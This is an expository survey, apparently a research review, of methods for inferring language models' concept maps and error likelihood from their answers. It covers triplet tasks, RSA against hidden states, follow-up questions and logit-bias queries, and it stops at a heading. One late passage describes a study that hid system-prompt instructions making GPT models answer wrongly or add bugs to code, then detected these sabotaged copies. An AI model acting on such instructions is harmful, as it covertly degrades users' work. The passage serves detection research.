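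If two tasks produce different maps of the same concepts, it is hard to speak of "the" representation behind a model's answers. Suppose one map puts the turtle next to the tortoise and the other puts it next to the toad. If the model used the same knowledge about turtles in both tasks, the maps should agree, apart from noise. If they don't, at least one of them reflects something specific to its task, such as how the model handles a rating scale. That map still describes the answers it came from, but it is a poor guide to how the model will answer other kinds of questions.

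Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual "core". In leading theories of human memory, a common core supports behavior across many tasks. Changing a language model's instructions changes its hidden states, and so may change how it organizes its concepts.

The evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. GPT-3's maps from feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variance, as much as the human maps from triplets and ratings did. The large disagreements all involve pairwise ratings, so the cause may simply be that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale.

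Noise could have the same effect. For ordinary correlations, the highest value that two measures can reach is

r_max = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The human ratings had a reliability of 0.98. If GPT-3's ratings had a reliability of only 0.5 and its triplets 0.8, the two resulting maps would correlate at no more than 0.63 and share at most 40% of their variance, even if the underlying concepts were perfectly stable.

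The human figures may also overstate how consistent people are. The human maps from triplets and ratings mostly separated tools from reptiles, with little structure inside each group. Two maps can share a lot of variance just because both have that gap. Human results depend on the task in other studies too. According to *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), free association, in which people name whatever a word brings to mind, correlates only moderately with other measures.

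*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) later cited the result as a fundamental difference between people and language models in general, although GPT-3 was the only closed model that did the three tasks.

### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Another way to make a map is to have a model rate each word on many qualities and use the ratings as the word's coordinates. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the qualities, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, did not refer directly to the senses or the body. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smell, and five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it with their hands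 or legs.

The models agreed with people much more closely on the first seven qualities than on the senses and movement. In the preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. Both models had correlations above 0.90 for how pleasant a word is, but for the role of the feet and legs, GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.38 and GPT-4's was 0.58.

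People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. For GPT-4, they found no evidence of lower agreement on any of the seven general qualities, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five kinds of movement. PaLM, Gemini and GPT-3.5 showed lower agreement on every sense and every kind of movement.

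GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 came on qualities related to vision. Its correlation with people on the visual quality itself was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues link these gains to GPT-4's training on images. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways OpenAI has not disclosed.

Whether a map made from ratings looks human depends partly on which qualities the researchers choose. Good ratings don't guarantee a good map, because the map depends on all the qualities together. Pasta and roses may both score high on smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles because of its taste and appearance. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of sentences fairly well but reproduced the pattern of similarities among the sentences much less well.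 People's patterns correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.85. Even in a second study, on sarcasm and Gen Z slang, where the models did better, their patterns correlated with people's at only 0.55 to 0.75.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

No one seems to have published a repeat of Suresh and colleagues' three tasks on recent closed models. More recent work has compared either many models on a single task or a few tasks on a narrower set of concepts.

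Studdiford and colleagues gave each of 77 open models 35,000 anchored triplets drawn from 128 THINGS objects, and compared the resulting maps with the human one. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a human-like map. In the few model families that publish intermediate versions, the average variance shared with the human map rose from 27% for base models to 37% after two stages of this later training. Model size made no significant difference once they accounted for the other factors.

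Instruction tuning may have changed the models' concepts, as Studdiford and colleagues believe. But Hu and Frank's grammar tests suggested that base models also have trouble with the question format itself, which alone would distort their maps.

More capable models did not always have more human-like maps. Several open models had more human-like maps than GPT-5.4, a closed model with much higher scores on reasoning tests. The vectors of fastText, the program that did well on invented Italian words, also had a notably human-like layout.

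The shares of variance in this study are far below the 80% that Suresh and colleagues found for GPT-3's triplets. The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. This study used 128 varied objects and 30 dimensions, so separating tools from reptiles can't account for most of the variance.

The closest evidence on consistency comes from *Too Categorical to be Human*, which tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. Responding as if they were in each scenario, the models rated it on 17 qualities, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. When asked directly which quality distinguishes two emotions, the models gave answers that closely matched the quality that separated those emotions in their ratings.

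That is more consistency than GPT-3 showed, but the test was easier because both questions used the same list of qualities, whereas Suresh and colleagues' tasks shared little besides the concepts.

The models' maps of emotions had the same broad layout as the maps of 72 people, but different emotions were further apart and instances of the same emotion were closer together. Different models agreed with one another more than groups of people did. Giving the models less information about the emotion, or having them answer as people of different backgrounds, didn't make the layout more like people's. A model can therefore be consistent across questions because its concepts are more sharply separated than people's.

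### From a human-like map to human-like representations

Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object representations are not identical to people's but share fundamental similarities with them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites their study as evidence that comparing how items cluster can reveal deep similarities between models and people. The results show that the models' choices follow stable patterns, many of which also appear in people's choices. Inferring similar representations from these shared patterns requires two more steps, both of which are uncertain.

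The choices might reflect how the model organizes objects, or they might reflect what it has learned about how people describe them. Its training text contains many statements that badgers are mammals and that lemons are sour, along with psychology papers about similarity. Some prompts call for a prediction about people, such as Xu and colleagues' prompt for emotional arousal, which instructs the model to indicate "how arousing human beings think each word is". Good answers to this prompt show that the model can predict human opinion, but not that it has the same reaction.

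ChatGPT-3.5 could have used another shortcut in Du and colleagues' test, because the prompt included descriptions. WordNet's definitions of "badger" and "bear" both mention mammals with strong claws, so a model given a badger, a bear and a hammer could find the odd one out by matching words in the prompt. Gemini, which was given photographs, could not have done this. Repeating some of the triplets with names alone would show how much the descriptions contributed.

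FastText produces a fairly human-like layout of objects by learning which words occur near one another in text. A similar layout from a language model may therefore show only that the model has learned the same word statistics. People may also acquire concepts partly from these statistics, especially for things they have never seen. Even so, the map can't distinguish a model that shares much of human conceptual knowledge from one that shares only the part that comes from word statistics.

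A good fit doesn't establish the other step, that the model uses something like the map to make its choices. A program could contain no coordinates, only lists of foods, vehicles and red things. For each set of three objects, it could check the lists and pick the odd one out at random, with the probabilities from the tomato and fire engine example. SPoSE would fit its choices perfectly with the columns "food", "vehicle" and "red". The map would correctly identify what the choices depend on, even though the program doesn't multiply columns of numbers.

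Some features of the map also come from the algorithm. SPoSE allows no negative numbers and penalizes large ones, which makes each dimension easier to name. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions because the human map had 66. But when they applied the method to random representations as a control, the dimensions made no sense, so the method alone doesn't produce categories like "animal" and "food".

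Distances on a map may not capture similarity. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that human similarity judgments break the mathematical rules of distance. For example, people tend to say that North Korea is more like China than China is like North Korea, while the distance between two points is the same in both directions. SPoSE's products avoid some of these rules, since a tomato can resemble a fire engine, and a fire engine an ambulance, without the tomato resembling the ambulance at all. But the products are still the same in both directions. Odd-one-out questions don't test for direction, so a map can predict the answers very well without capturing this asymmetry at all.

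All of this applies to people as well. Zheng, Baker and colleagues' map doesn't reveal how a brain compares a tomato with a lipstick. But it also predicted judgments that people had made in other tasks, which strengthens the case that it represents human concepts. Du and colleagues tested their models' maps mostly on more choices of the same kind. They also used the maps to sort the objects into 18 categories, with 83.4% accuracy for ChatGPT-3.5 and 78.3% for Gemini, but the categories came from the database, not from other answers by the models.

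Researchers can run the missing test on a closed model with text alone. They would build a map from its odd-one-out choices and use the map to predict the model's answers to other questions, such as which features two objects share or how typical a robin is of birds. Thirty concepts give only 4,060 triplets and 435 pairs, so researchers could ask every question several times, in different orders, and measure each task's reliability before comparing the maps. With an open model, they could also check the maps against hidden states, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does with separate maps from forced choices and free associations. If the triplet map predicted the other answers about as well as their reliability allows, GPT-3's inconsistency would no longer be a reason to doubt that the newer model has a common store of concepts.

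## Checking such maps against a model's hidden states

*From Associations to Activations*, by Louis Schiekiera and four colleagues, compared maps built from a model's choices with the same model's hidden states. It used eight instruction-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and phi-4.

### Picking related words and producing them

The models did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns. In forced choice, the model received a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so every noun appeared with that cue exactly once. This made about 1.57 million questions per model.

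In free association, the model receives only the cue and writes five single words associated with it. Each model did this 126 times per cue, with random sampling. This produced 630 associations for each cue, nearly the same as the 626 picks from the other task.

The models often broke the rules of the forced choice, for example by naming a word that was not on the list. The first answer was valid 97% of the time for phi-4 but only 62% for rnj-1. After a reminder of the rules and up to five more attempts, 97.5% of the picks were usable.

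### From picks to similarities

Two cues count as similar if the model gives similar responses to both. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model picks these words for three cues:

| Cue | Words picked |
|---|---|
| Bread | kitchen, food, sandwich, slice |
| Cheese | kitchen, food, sandwich, milk |
| Knife | kitchen, slice, blade, fork |

"Kitchen" appears in every row, so it doesn't help to tell the cues apart. Schiekiera and colleagues reduce the influence of such words with a measure called positive pointwise mutual information:

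PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))])

P(i, j) is the share of all picks that pair cue i with response j, P(i) is the share that involve cue i, and P(j) is the share that involve response j. The example has 12 picks. For bread and "kitchen", the ratio is (1/12) / (4/12 · 3/12) = 1, and its logarithm is 0. A word picked for two of the cues gets log 1.5, or 0.405, and a word picked for only one gets log 3, or 1.099.

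Each cue now has a row of weights, and the similarity of two rows u and v is their cosine:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_j v_j / (√Σ u_j² · √Σ v_j²)

Bread and cheese share "food" and "sandwich" and have a similarity of 0.38. Bread and knife share only "slice" and have a similarity of 0.15. Cheese and knife have a similarity of 0. With raw counts, the three values would have been 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, all raised by "kitchen".

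The researchers put each noun into a prompt and read its hidden state at a given layer. They then subtracted the average hidden state of all the nouns, because hidden states within a model tend to point in roughly the same direction, which would make unrelated words look alike. Finally, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of nouns.

### Comparing the two tables

The rows of picks have thousands of columns that stand for words. The hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model, and none of these numbers corresponds to a particular word. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare brain recordings with a computer model, because they don't know which unit of the model corresponds to which measurement. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method of that name, which avoids matching the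 units. It correlates the two tables of similarities instead:

r = Σ (a_p − ā)(b_p − b̄) / √[Σ (a_p − ā)² · Σ (b_p − b̄)²]

Here p runs over pairs of words, a_p is a pair's similarity in one table, b_p is its similarity in the other, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Continuing the example with invented hidden states:

| Pair | Similarity from picks | Similarity from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Bread and cheese | 0.38 | 0.50 |
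| Bread and knife | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cheese and knife | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The correlation is about 0.80. Bread and cheese are the closest pair in both tables, but the furthest pair differs. Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs that 5,000 nouns can form.

They used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation given above. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend correlating the ranks of the similarities in most cases, because there is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relationship between two such tables. A map that ranked all the pairs correctly by similarity could still have a Pearson correlation below 1.

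### A correlation of 0.43

For comparison, Schiekiera and colleagues also correlated each model's hidden states with three tables that used nothing from that model. Two came from fastText and BERT. The third, which they call the cross-model consensus, averaged the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models over all their layers. These are the mean correlations over models, layers and prompts, and their squares:

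| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 55% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 18% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 4% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 3% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 1% |

The favorable reading is that a method using only text recovered real internal structure. If the picks were unrelated to the hidden states, the correlation would be near zero. Word co-occurrence, as captured by fastText, correlates with the hidden states less than half as strongly as the picks do.

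However, the forced-choice map does not account for 82% of the variation in the hidden-state similarities. The study reports the more favorable figure that forced choice reaches roughly 58% of the consensus's alignment (0.43 divided by 0.74), but it reaches a third when measured by shared variance.

Noise may explain some of the shortfall. A model computes the same hidden states every time it reads the same text, so the noise is mostly in the picks. Each noun appeared only once with each cue, in one position on one list. Nili and colleagues advise estimating how high such a correlation could go given the noise, but Schiekiera and colleagues don't report an estimate. They could make one by dividing the response words into two random halves, building a map from each half and correlating the two maps. This method would also work for a closed model.

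The consensus had an advantage because it compares hidden states with other hidden states, extracted with the same prompts, and averages about 250 layers, which removes a lot of noise. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found artifacts in other comparisons between models. Long hidden-state vectors can look similar by chance under several common measures, and choosing the best match among many pairs of layers raises scores further. The 0.74 is probably not an artifact of this kind, because the consensus averages over layers instead of choosing the best. Also, if the words in one of the tables were shuffled, the Pearson correlation between the tables would be zero on average, however long the vectors.

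### The nearest neighbors

A correlation over random pairs mostly measures the broad layout of a map, because two random nouns are seldom closely related. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore also checked whether the maps agreed about each word's nearest neighbors:

overlap = (number of words among the k nearest in both tables) / k

Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected overlap between unrelated tables is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbors compared and n is the number of items. With 5,000 words, that is 0.1% for the five nearest neighbors and 4% for the 200 nearest.

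| Source of the similarities | Five nearest | 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 15% | 21% |
| BERT | 16% | 19% |
| Chance | 0.1% | 4% |

Forced choice finds only one of the five nearest neighbors, though that is 200 times better than chance. Free association finds almost as many (18% of them), although it did far worse in the correlations.

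Researchers disagree about which features of a map different models share. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. After they corrected for chance, more capable language models still matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbors, but this trend largely disappeared in measures of the whole layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that these measures differ in two ways, because the neighbor measure considers only which items are close, while the others cover the whole layout and also depend on numerical distances or similarities. The paper instead joins all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. By this measure, agreement about the whole layout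 also grew with capability.

Agreement weakened when You and colleagues required the distances to match too. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the two models' distances for that link, each relative to the model's own scale. This is a demanding test. At τ = 0.01, their "moderate" setting, a difference of 1% between the distances reduces the weight to 0.37. Few people who say that two models have similar maps mean that the distances agree to within 1%. But the result does suggest some caution about the numbers on a map. "Bread is closer to cheese than to knife" is a safer claim to carry over from one model to another than "bread is 2.5 times as similar to cheese".

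### Why forced choice did better

Forced choice produces many more different responses per cue than free association. Each noun comes up once per cue, so a cue's 610 or so usable picks are all different words. The 630 free associations for a cue contain only about 22 different words on average, because the models kept repeating themselves. Free associations could also be any word, and each model used about 18,600 different ones in total.

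In forced choice, two unrelated cues with 610 picks each out of 4,999 nouns will share about 74 by chance. The actual overlap varies around that number, so even "violin" and "tractor" get a finely graded similarity. In free association, "violin" probably shares no responses with either "tractor" or "mayor", so both pairs get a similarity of zero, as do most random pairs. Free association recorded close relationships about as well as forced choice did, but it recorded hardly any distant ones, and the correlation depends mainly on the distant ones.

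Schiekiera and colleagues give a similar explanation, and one of their checks supports it. When they compressed the thousands of response columns into a few hundred, so that two cues could count as similar without sharing the same words, the free association map matched the hidden states more closely, while the forced-choice map hardly changed.

Much of the useful information was therefore in picks that look arbitrary. When none of the 16 candidates has much to do with "violin", the model still has to name two, and a reader of the transcript would probably dismiss the answer as a guess. Forced choice also had a larger advantage for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. Its correlation with the hidden states exceeded that of free association by 0.32 for words about thinking and 0.29 for feelings, but only 0.10 for food.

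### Which hidden states

Because a noun's hidden state depends on the text around it, Schiekiera and colleagues read the hidden states in four ways, which gave different correlations:

| Text containing the noun | Forced choice | Free association | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences from the web, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| "What is the meaning of the word ...?" | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0.8 |
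| Forced-choice instructions, without candidates | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 0.8 |
| Free association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 0.8 |

The forced-choice map fit hidden states from the free association instructions as well as it fit those from the forced-choice instructions. The last three prompts all present a noun by itself, as both tasks do. In web sentences, the noun appears in different senses and among other topics, and averaging mixes these together.

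The best layer also depended on the prompt. The forced-choice map fit best about 30% of the way through the network with the three prompts that present the noun by itself, and about 72% of the way through with the web sentences. Correlations varied widely across models too. Averaged over layers, the correlation was 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions and 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with the web sentences.

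Reporting only the best layer would raise the correlation above 0.43, but part of the increase would be luck. As Gröger and colleagues explain, the highest of many scores tends to be high even when there is no real similarity. The larger problem for closed models is that a map built from choices doesn't indicate which layer or context it describes. Such a map of GPT-6 Astra would probably resemble some of the model's hidden states much more than others.

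### What a model's own answers add

Since other models' hidden states are such a good guide, Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether the target model's own behavior adds anything to them. They predicted the hidden-state similarity of each pair of words with a weighted sum:

predicted similarity = b₀ + b₁ · fastText + b₂ · BERT + b₃ · other models + b₄ · forced choice + b₅ · free association

They fitted the weights on pairs from 4,000 of the nouns and tested them on pairs from the remaining 1,000. The formula explained 56.9% of the variance without the last two terms and 58.7% with them, so the model's own behavior accounted for about 4% of the variance that the other sources left unexplained.

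Forced choice alone added 2.2 points, and free association alone added 0.2. The two together added only 1.8, which is odd but possible, because an extra term can make predictions for new words worse. The researchers don't comment on this. The gain was also uneven. In one of the 32 combinations of model and prompt, Gemma 2 9B with the averaged web sentences, it was 15.9 points, about a quarter of the total over all the combinations. When the researchers didn't subtract the average hidden state first, the gain from forced choice shrank to 0.4 points, though it stayed positive for every model.

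Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures structure specific to the model. The regression is weak evidence for this, because forced choice may instead measure knowledge that all the models share, such as that bread goes with cheese, and make up for flaws in the consensus table. In that case, Llama's picks would improve predictions of Gemma's hidden states as much as Gemma's own picks do. Schiekiera and colleagues don't report this comparison. Song and colleagues made one of this kind when they tested whether models can report their own word probabilities, and the models failed it.

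The picks do differ between models. A classifier that saw how similar a cue was to 1,000 other words in one model's forced-choice map identified the model 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With free association, its accuracy was 58.7%. The classifier had seen none of these words in training. But a distinctive map doesn't necessarily reflect distinctive hidden states. If one model follows the list order more than another, or answers more erratically, its similarities will be lower overall, and a classifier can use that to identify it.

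If a closed model resembles the eight models in the study, averaging the hidden states of a few open models would probably give a better estimate of how it arranges common nouns than asking it 1.57 million questions. But the average wouldn't help a researcher find where the closed model differs from the others, which is usually what researchers want to know.

### Same answers, different hidden states

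A model's behavior can't fully determine its hidden states, because different hidden states can produce the same outputs. Suppose a simple network represents two words by the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in both by 3 and have the next layer divide it by 3, the network's outputs stay the same, so no prompt could distinguish the two versions. But the hidden states are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

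*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzed this freedom in deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. Representational similarity analysis reliably indicated whether two networks computed the same function only when further constraints left a single possible table of similarities. Without those constraints, the correlations varied unpredictably, even between networks with identical outputs.

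Similarity tables can also mislead in networks that learn more complicated functions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that simple features can dominate a network's hidden states. Two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even can appear less similar to each other than to a third network that computes only simple features.

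Language models cannot be this arbitrary, or forced choice would not have reached 0.43 and other models 0.74. Training evidently pushes them toward similar arrangements. But researchers have observed this in eight models of similar size and design, and it may not hold for a model trained differently. The correlation also does not show that a model uses the matching part of its hidden states to make its picks. Schiekiera and colleagues propose testing this by changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the forced-choice map shifts as predicted.

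### From eight open models to a closed one

Schiekiera and colleagues say that their protocol applies "in principle" to closed models, since they have checked it against hidden states in open ones. Checking a method on open models first is the right order of work. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), which studies groups of models only through their text, likewise recommends follow-up experiments on open models with probes and interventions. It also describes its earlier version's vocabulary of internal representations as premature.

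The check applies to a closed model only to the extent that the model resembles the ones tested. The leading closed models probably have far more than 14 billion parameters. The words tested were common nouns, and even among these the correlation fell from 0.47 for the most frequent third to 0.37 for the least frequent. Verbs, rare words and other languages remain untested, as does the odd-one-out task that Du and colleagues used for their maps of ChatGPT and Gemini. Schiekiera and colleagues list comparisons of three items among the tasks to try next.

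Reasoning may matter more than size. The eight models had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A closed model whose reasoning is always on may go through the 16 candidates one by one and settle on a principle, such as preferring things found in the same room. Its picks would then depend on the reasoning text as well as on the hidden states of the cue. Researchers could measure how much this changes the map by running the protocol on an open reasoning model with reasoning on and then off.

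A smaller vocabulary would also greatly reduce the number of questions, which grows with roughly the square of the vocabulary's size. With 500 nouns, the protocol needs about 16,000 questions instead of 1.57 million. Each cue would then have only 64 picks, making the map noisier, but researchers could repeat the protocol dozens of times with newly shuffled lists and still ask fewer questions overall. The repetitions would average out the model's preference for certain positions and let researchers estimate the map's reliability. Repetition is hard to avoid anyway with models such as Claude Fable 5, whose fixed temperature of 1.0 rules out the deterministic answers that Schiekiera and colleagues collected.

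## Follow-up questions used in place of hidden states

Sam and colleagues wanted to predict whether a closed model's answer to a particular question is wrong, a narrower aim than that of Schiekiera and colleagues, who studied how a model arranges thousands of words. With an open model, a researcher could train a probe on the hidden state to make this prediction. Sam and colleagues instead asked the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer and used its replies in place of the hidden state.

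### From fifty replies to a prediction

Suppose a model has answered a word problem with "18". The experimenter sends back the problem, the answer and a follow-up question, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and records the probability that the model replies "yes". Each of the other follow-ups goes out in a separate request with the same problem and answer. For a question x, an answer a and the follow-up q_j, the recorded number is

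z_j = P("yes" | x, a, q_j)

with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" scaled to add up to 1. Sam and colleagues wrote nine of the questions themselves, mostly variations on "Are you sure?", and had GPT-4 generate 40 more. They also recorded the model's confidence before it saw its own answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option.

A linear classifier (logistic regression) combines these numbers:

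P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_j w_j · z_j))

The researchers fit the weights w_j and the constant b to answers they had already marked right or wrong. For the GPT models, they used up to 1,000 marked answers per test.

### Mathematics and code

Sam and colleagues compared the method with two others that rely on repeated sampling. Self-consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked ten times. Semantic entropy first groups the ten answers by meaning and then measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. These are the AUCs for predicting which answers were right, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (CodeContests):

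| Test | Model | Follow-ups | Semantic entropy | Self-consistency | "Do you think your answer is correct?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Code | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The follow-ups did best in every comparison, though only narrowly for GPT-3.5 on mathematics. Self-consistency was no better than guessing on code, probably because two samples of a long program rarely match even when both work. The last column is more surprising, because asking the model outright whether it was correct revealed almost nothing, yet the replies to fifty such questions were informative when properly weighted.

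The comparison favors the follow-ups in one respect, because they need marked answers and the other two methods, self-consistency and semantic entropy, don't. Even so, the follow-ups lost their advantage on questions with short factual answers. In tests of two GPT models on two collections of such questions, one of the other methods did better in three of the four cases.

### Against classifiers on hidden states

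For three sizes of Llama 3, Sam and colleagues could also train a classifier on the hidden state of the last token. The follow-ups had the higher AUC in 12 of 21 comparisons. These are the results for the two larger models:

| Test | Hidden state, 8B | Follow-ups, 8B | Hidden state, 70B | Follow-ups, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
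| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval (made-up claims) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Replies can't contain more information than the hidden states that produce them, but the classifier saw only one hidden state per question, which Sam and colleagues describe as the one at the last token position. If that was the end of the question, the classifier had no access to the answer it was supposed to judge, while every follow-up came after the answer. The results on the first two tests fit this explanation. Asking Llama about its confidence before it answered gave AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56, while asking afterward gave 0.78 to 0.92, already higher than the hidden-state classifier's AUCs for all three model sizes.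 A classifier trained on hidden states can also easily overfit a few thousand examples, because each hidden state has thousands of numbers.

The perfect score on hate speech makes the hidden state look better than the follow-ups, but it may have little to do with detecting uncertainty. If a model calls every text hateful, it is right exactly when the text is hateful, so a classifier that recognizes hate speech from the hidden state will predict the model's errors perfectly. Sam and colleagues don't report how often the model gave each answer, so this explanation is a guess.

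### When the interface withholds the probabilities

If an interface returns no token probabilities, the experimenter can ask each follow-up k times and use the share of "yes" replies. When the true probability is p, this share has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/k)

If the model answers "yes" to a follow-up question with probability p = 0.9, an estimate of p from k = 10 samples has a standard deviation of √(0.09/10), or about 0.095. The estimate will usually be 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, and about 35% of the time all ten replies will be "yes". Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 900 samples. Even with ten samples per question, 50 follow-up questions require 500 requests per answer, or half a million for 1,000 training answers.

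Sam and colleagues prove that the classifier's weights still approach the best possible ones as the number of marked answers n and the number of samples k both grow. The error shrinks at the rate

O(1/√n + √n/k)

The first term reflects the limited number of marked answers, and the second reflects the noise from sampling. The second term vanishes only if k, the number of samples, grows faster than √n. For n = 1,000, the first term is 0.03, while the second is 3.2 with 10 samples and 0.32 with 100. The result leaves out constants, so an experimenter can't use these numbers to decide whether 10 samples are enough.

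In a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, replacing the exact probabilities with samples lowered the AUC by less than 0.02. The AUC with exact probabilities was only 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a loss of 0.02 would be about a fifth of the classifier's lead. The same test on mathematics or code would have been more informative.

Sampling loses the most information when a model is nearly certain. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics from three open models, and 68% to 96% of the probabilities of "yes" lay near 0 or 1. Ten samples can hardly distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, since both will usually give ten "yes" replies. Replacing the full distribution with a list of the top 20 token probabilities, however, changed the AUC by less than 0.0001.

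### One biased query per question

Some interfaces have a "logit bias" setting, which adds a chosen number to one token's score before the model picks a token. This setting can be used to learn about a hidden probability without repeated sampling. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the model is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%.

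To find out whether the probability of "yes" is at least t, they add

b_t = −log(t / (1 − t))

to the score of "yes" and have the model choose the token with the higher score. For t = 0.8, the bias is −1.39. A model with a probability of 0.9 has a margin of 2.20 in favor of "yes", so it still answers "yes". At 0.7 the margin is only 0.85, and the answer changes to "no".

Repeating this with different thresholds would pin down the probability, but Plaud and colleagues allow only one query per question. They draw a random threshold T for each and record B, which is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. With Y = 1 when "yes" is the right answer and Y = 0 when it isn't, the question contributes

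2 · [Y · (1 − T) · (1 − B) + (1 − Y) · T · B]

The average of this quantity is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" is right, the quantity is zero for every threshold up to 0.9 and averages (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 over all thresholds. The random thresholds add at most 1/3 to the variance per question, so with 1,000 questions they contribute a standard deviation of at most about 0.018 to the average.

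Calibration error itself is harder to estimate this way. Under Plaud and colleagues' bounds, halving the estimate's typical error takes 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times when the probabilities are visible. The method also describes a model's confidence only over a whole set of questions, so it doesn't give the probability for each answer that Sam and colleagues' classifier needs.

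Few experimenters will be able to use this method on the strongest models. Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers no longer let users bias token scores. The method also assumes that the model always outputs the higher-scoring token, but Claude Fable 5 has a fixed temperature of 1.0, so it can output the lower-scoring one.

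### Recognizing a model by its replies

Different models reply differently to the same follow-up questions. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish GPT-4o-mini from GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, and it reached an AUC of 0.998 on both SQuAD and BoolQ. An experimenter with samples from both models could easily catch a provider that secretly served a cheaper model.

They also hid instructions in the system prompt, the text that an operator puts before a user's messages. Some copies of the GPT models had instructions to answer questions incorrectly or to add bugs to code. On BoolQ, the classifier identified the sabotaged copies with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. On code, it reached 99% and 100%. The BoolQ result is less impressive than it looks, because one of the harmful prompts cut GPT-3.5's own accuracy there from 87% to 32%, a drop that anyone could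 detect with an answer key and no follow-up questions.

When the system prompt made a milder change, however, telling GPT-4o-mini to be "a helpful and cautious assistant", the classifier could tell the two versions apart only 54% of the time. Sam and colleagues count this as a strength, because a harmless edit won't set off a false alarm. But an experimenter who needs to know whether the model is the same as last month would miss the change.

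Sam and colleagues report that their classifier distinguished Llama models stored with 16 bits per weight from the same models stored with 32 bits, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99. Rounding weights to 16 bits usually changes a model's output very little, so the classifier may have detected some other difference between the runs.

### When the model changes between experiments

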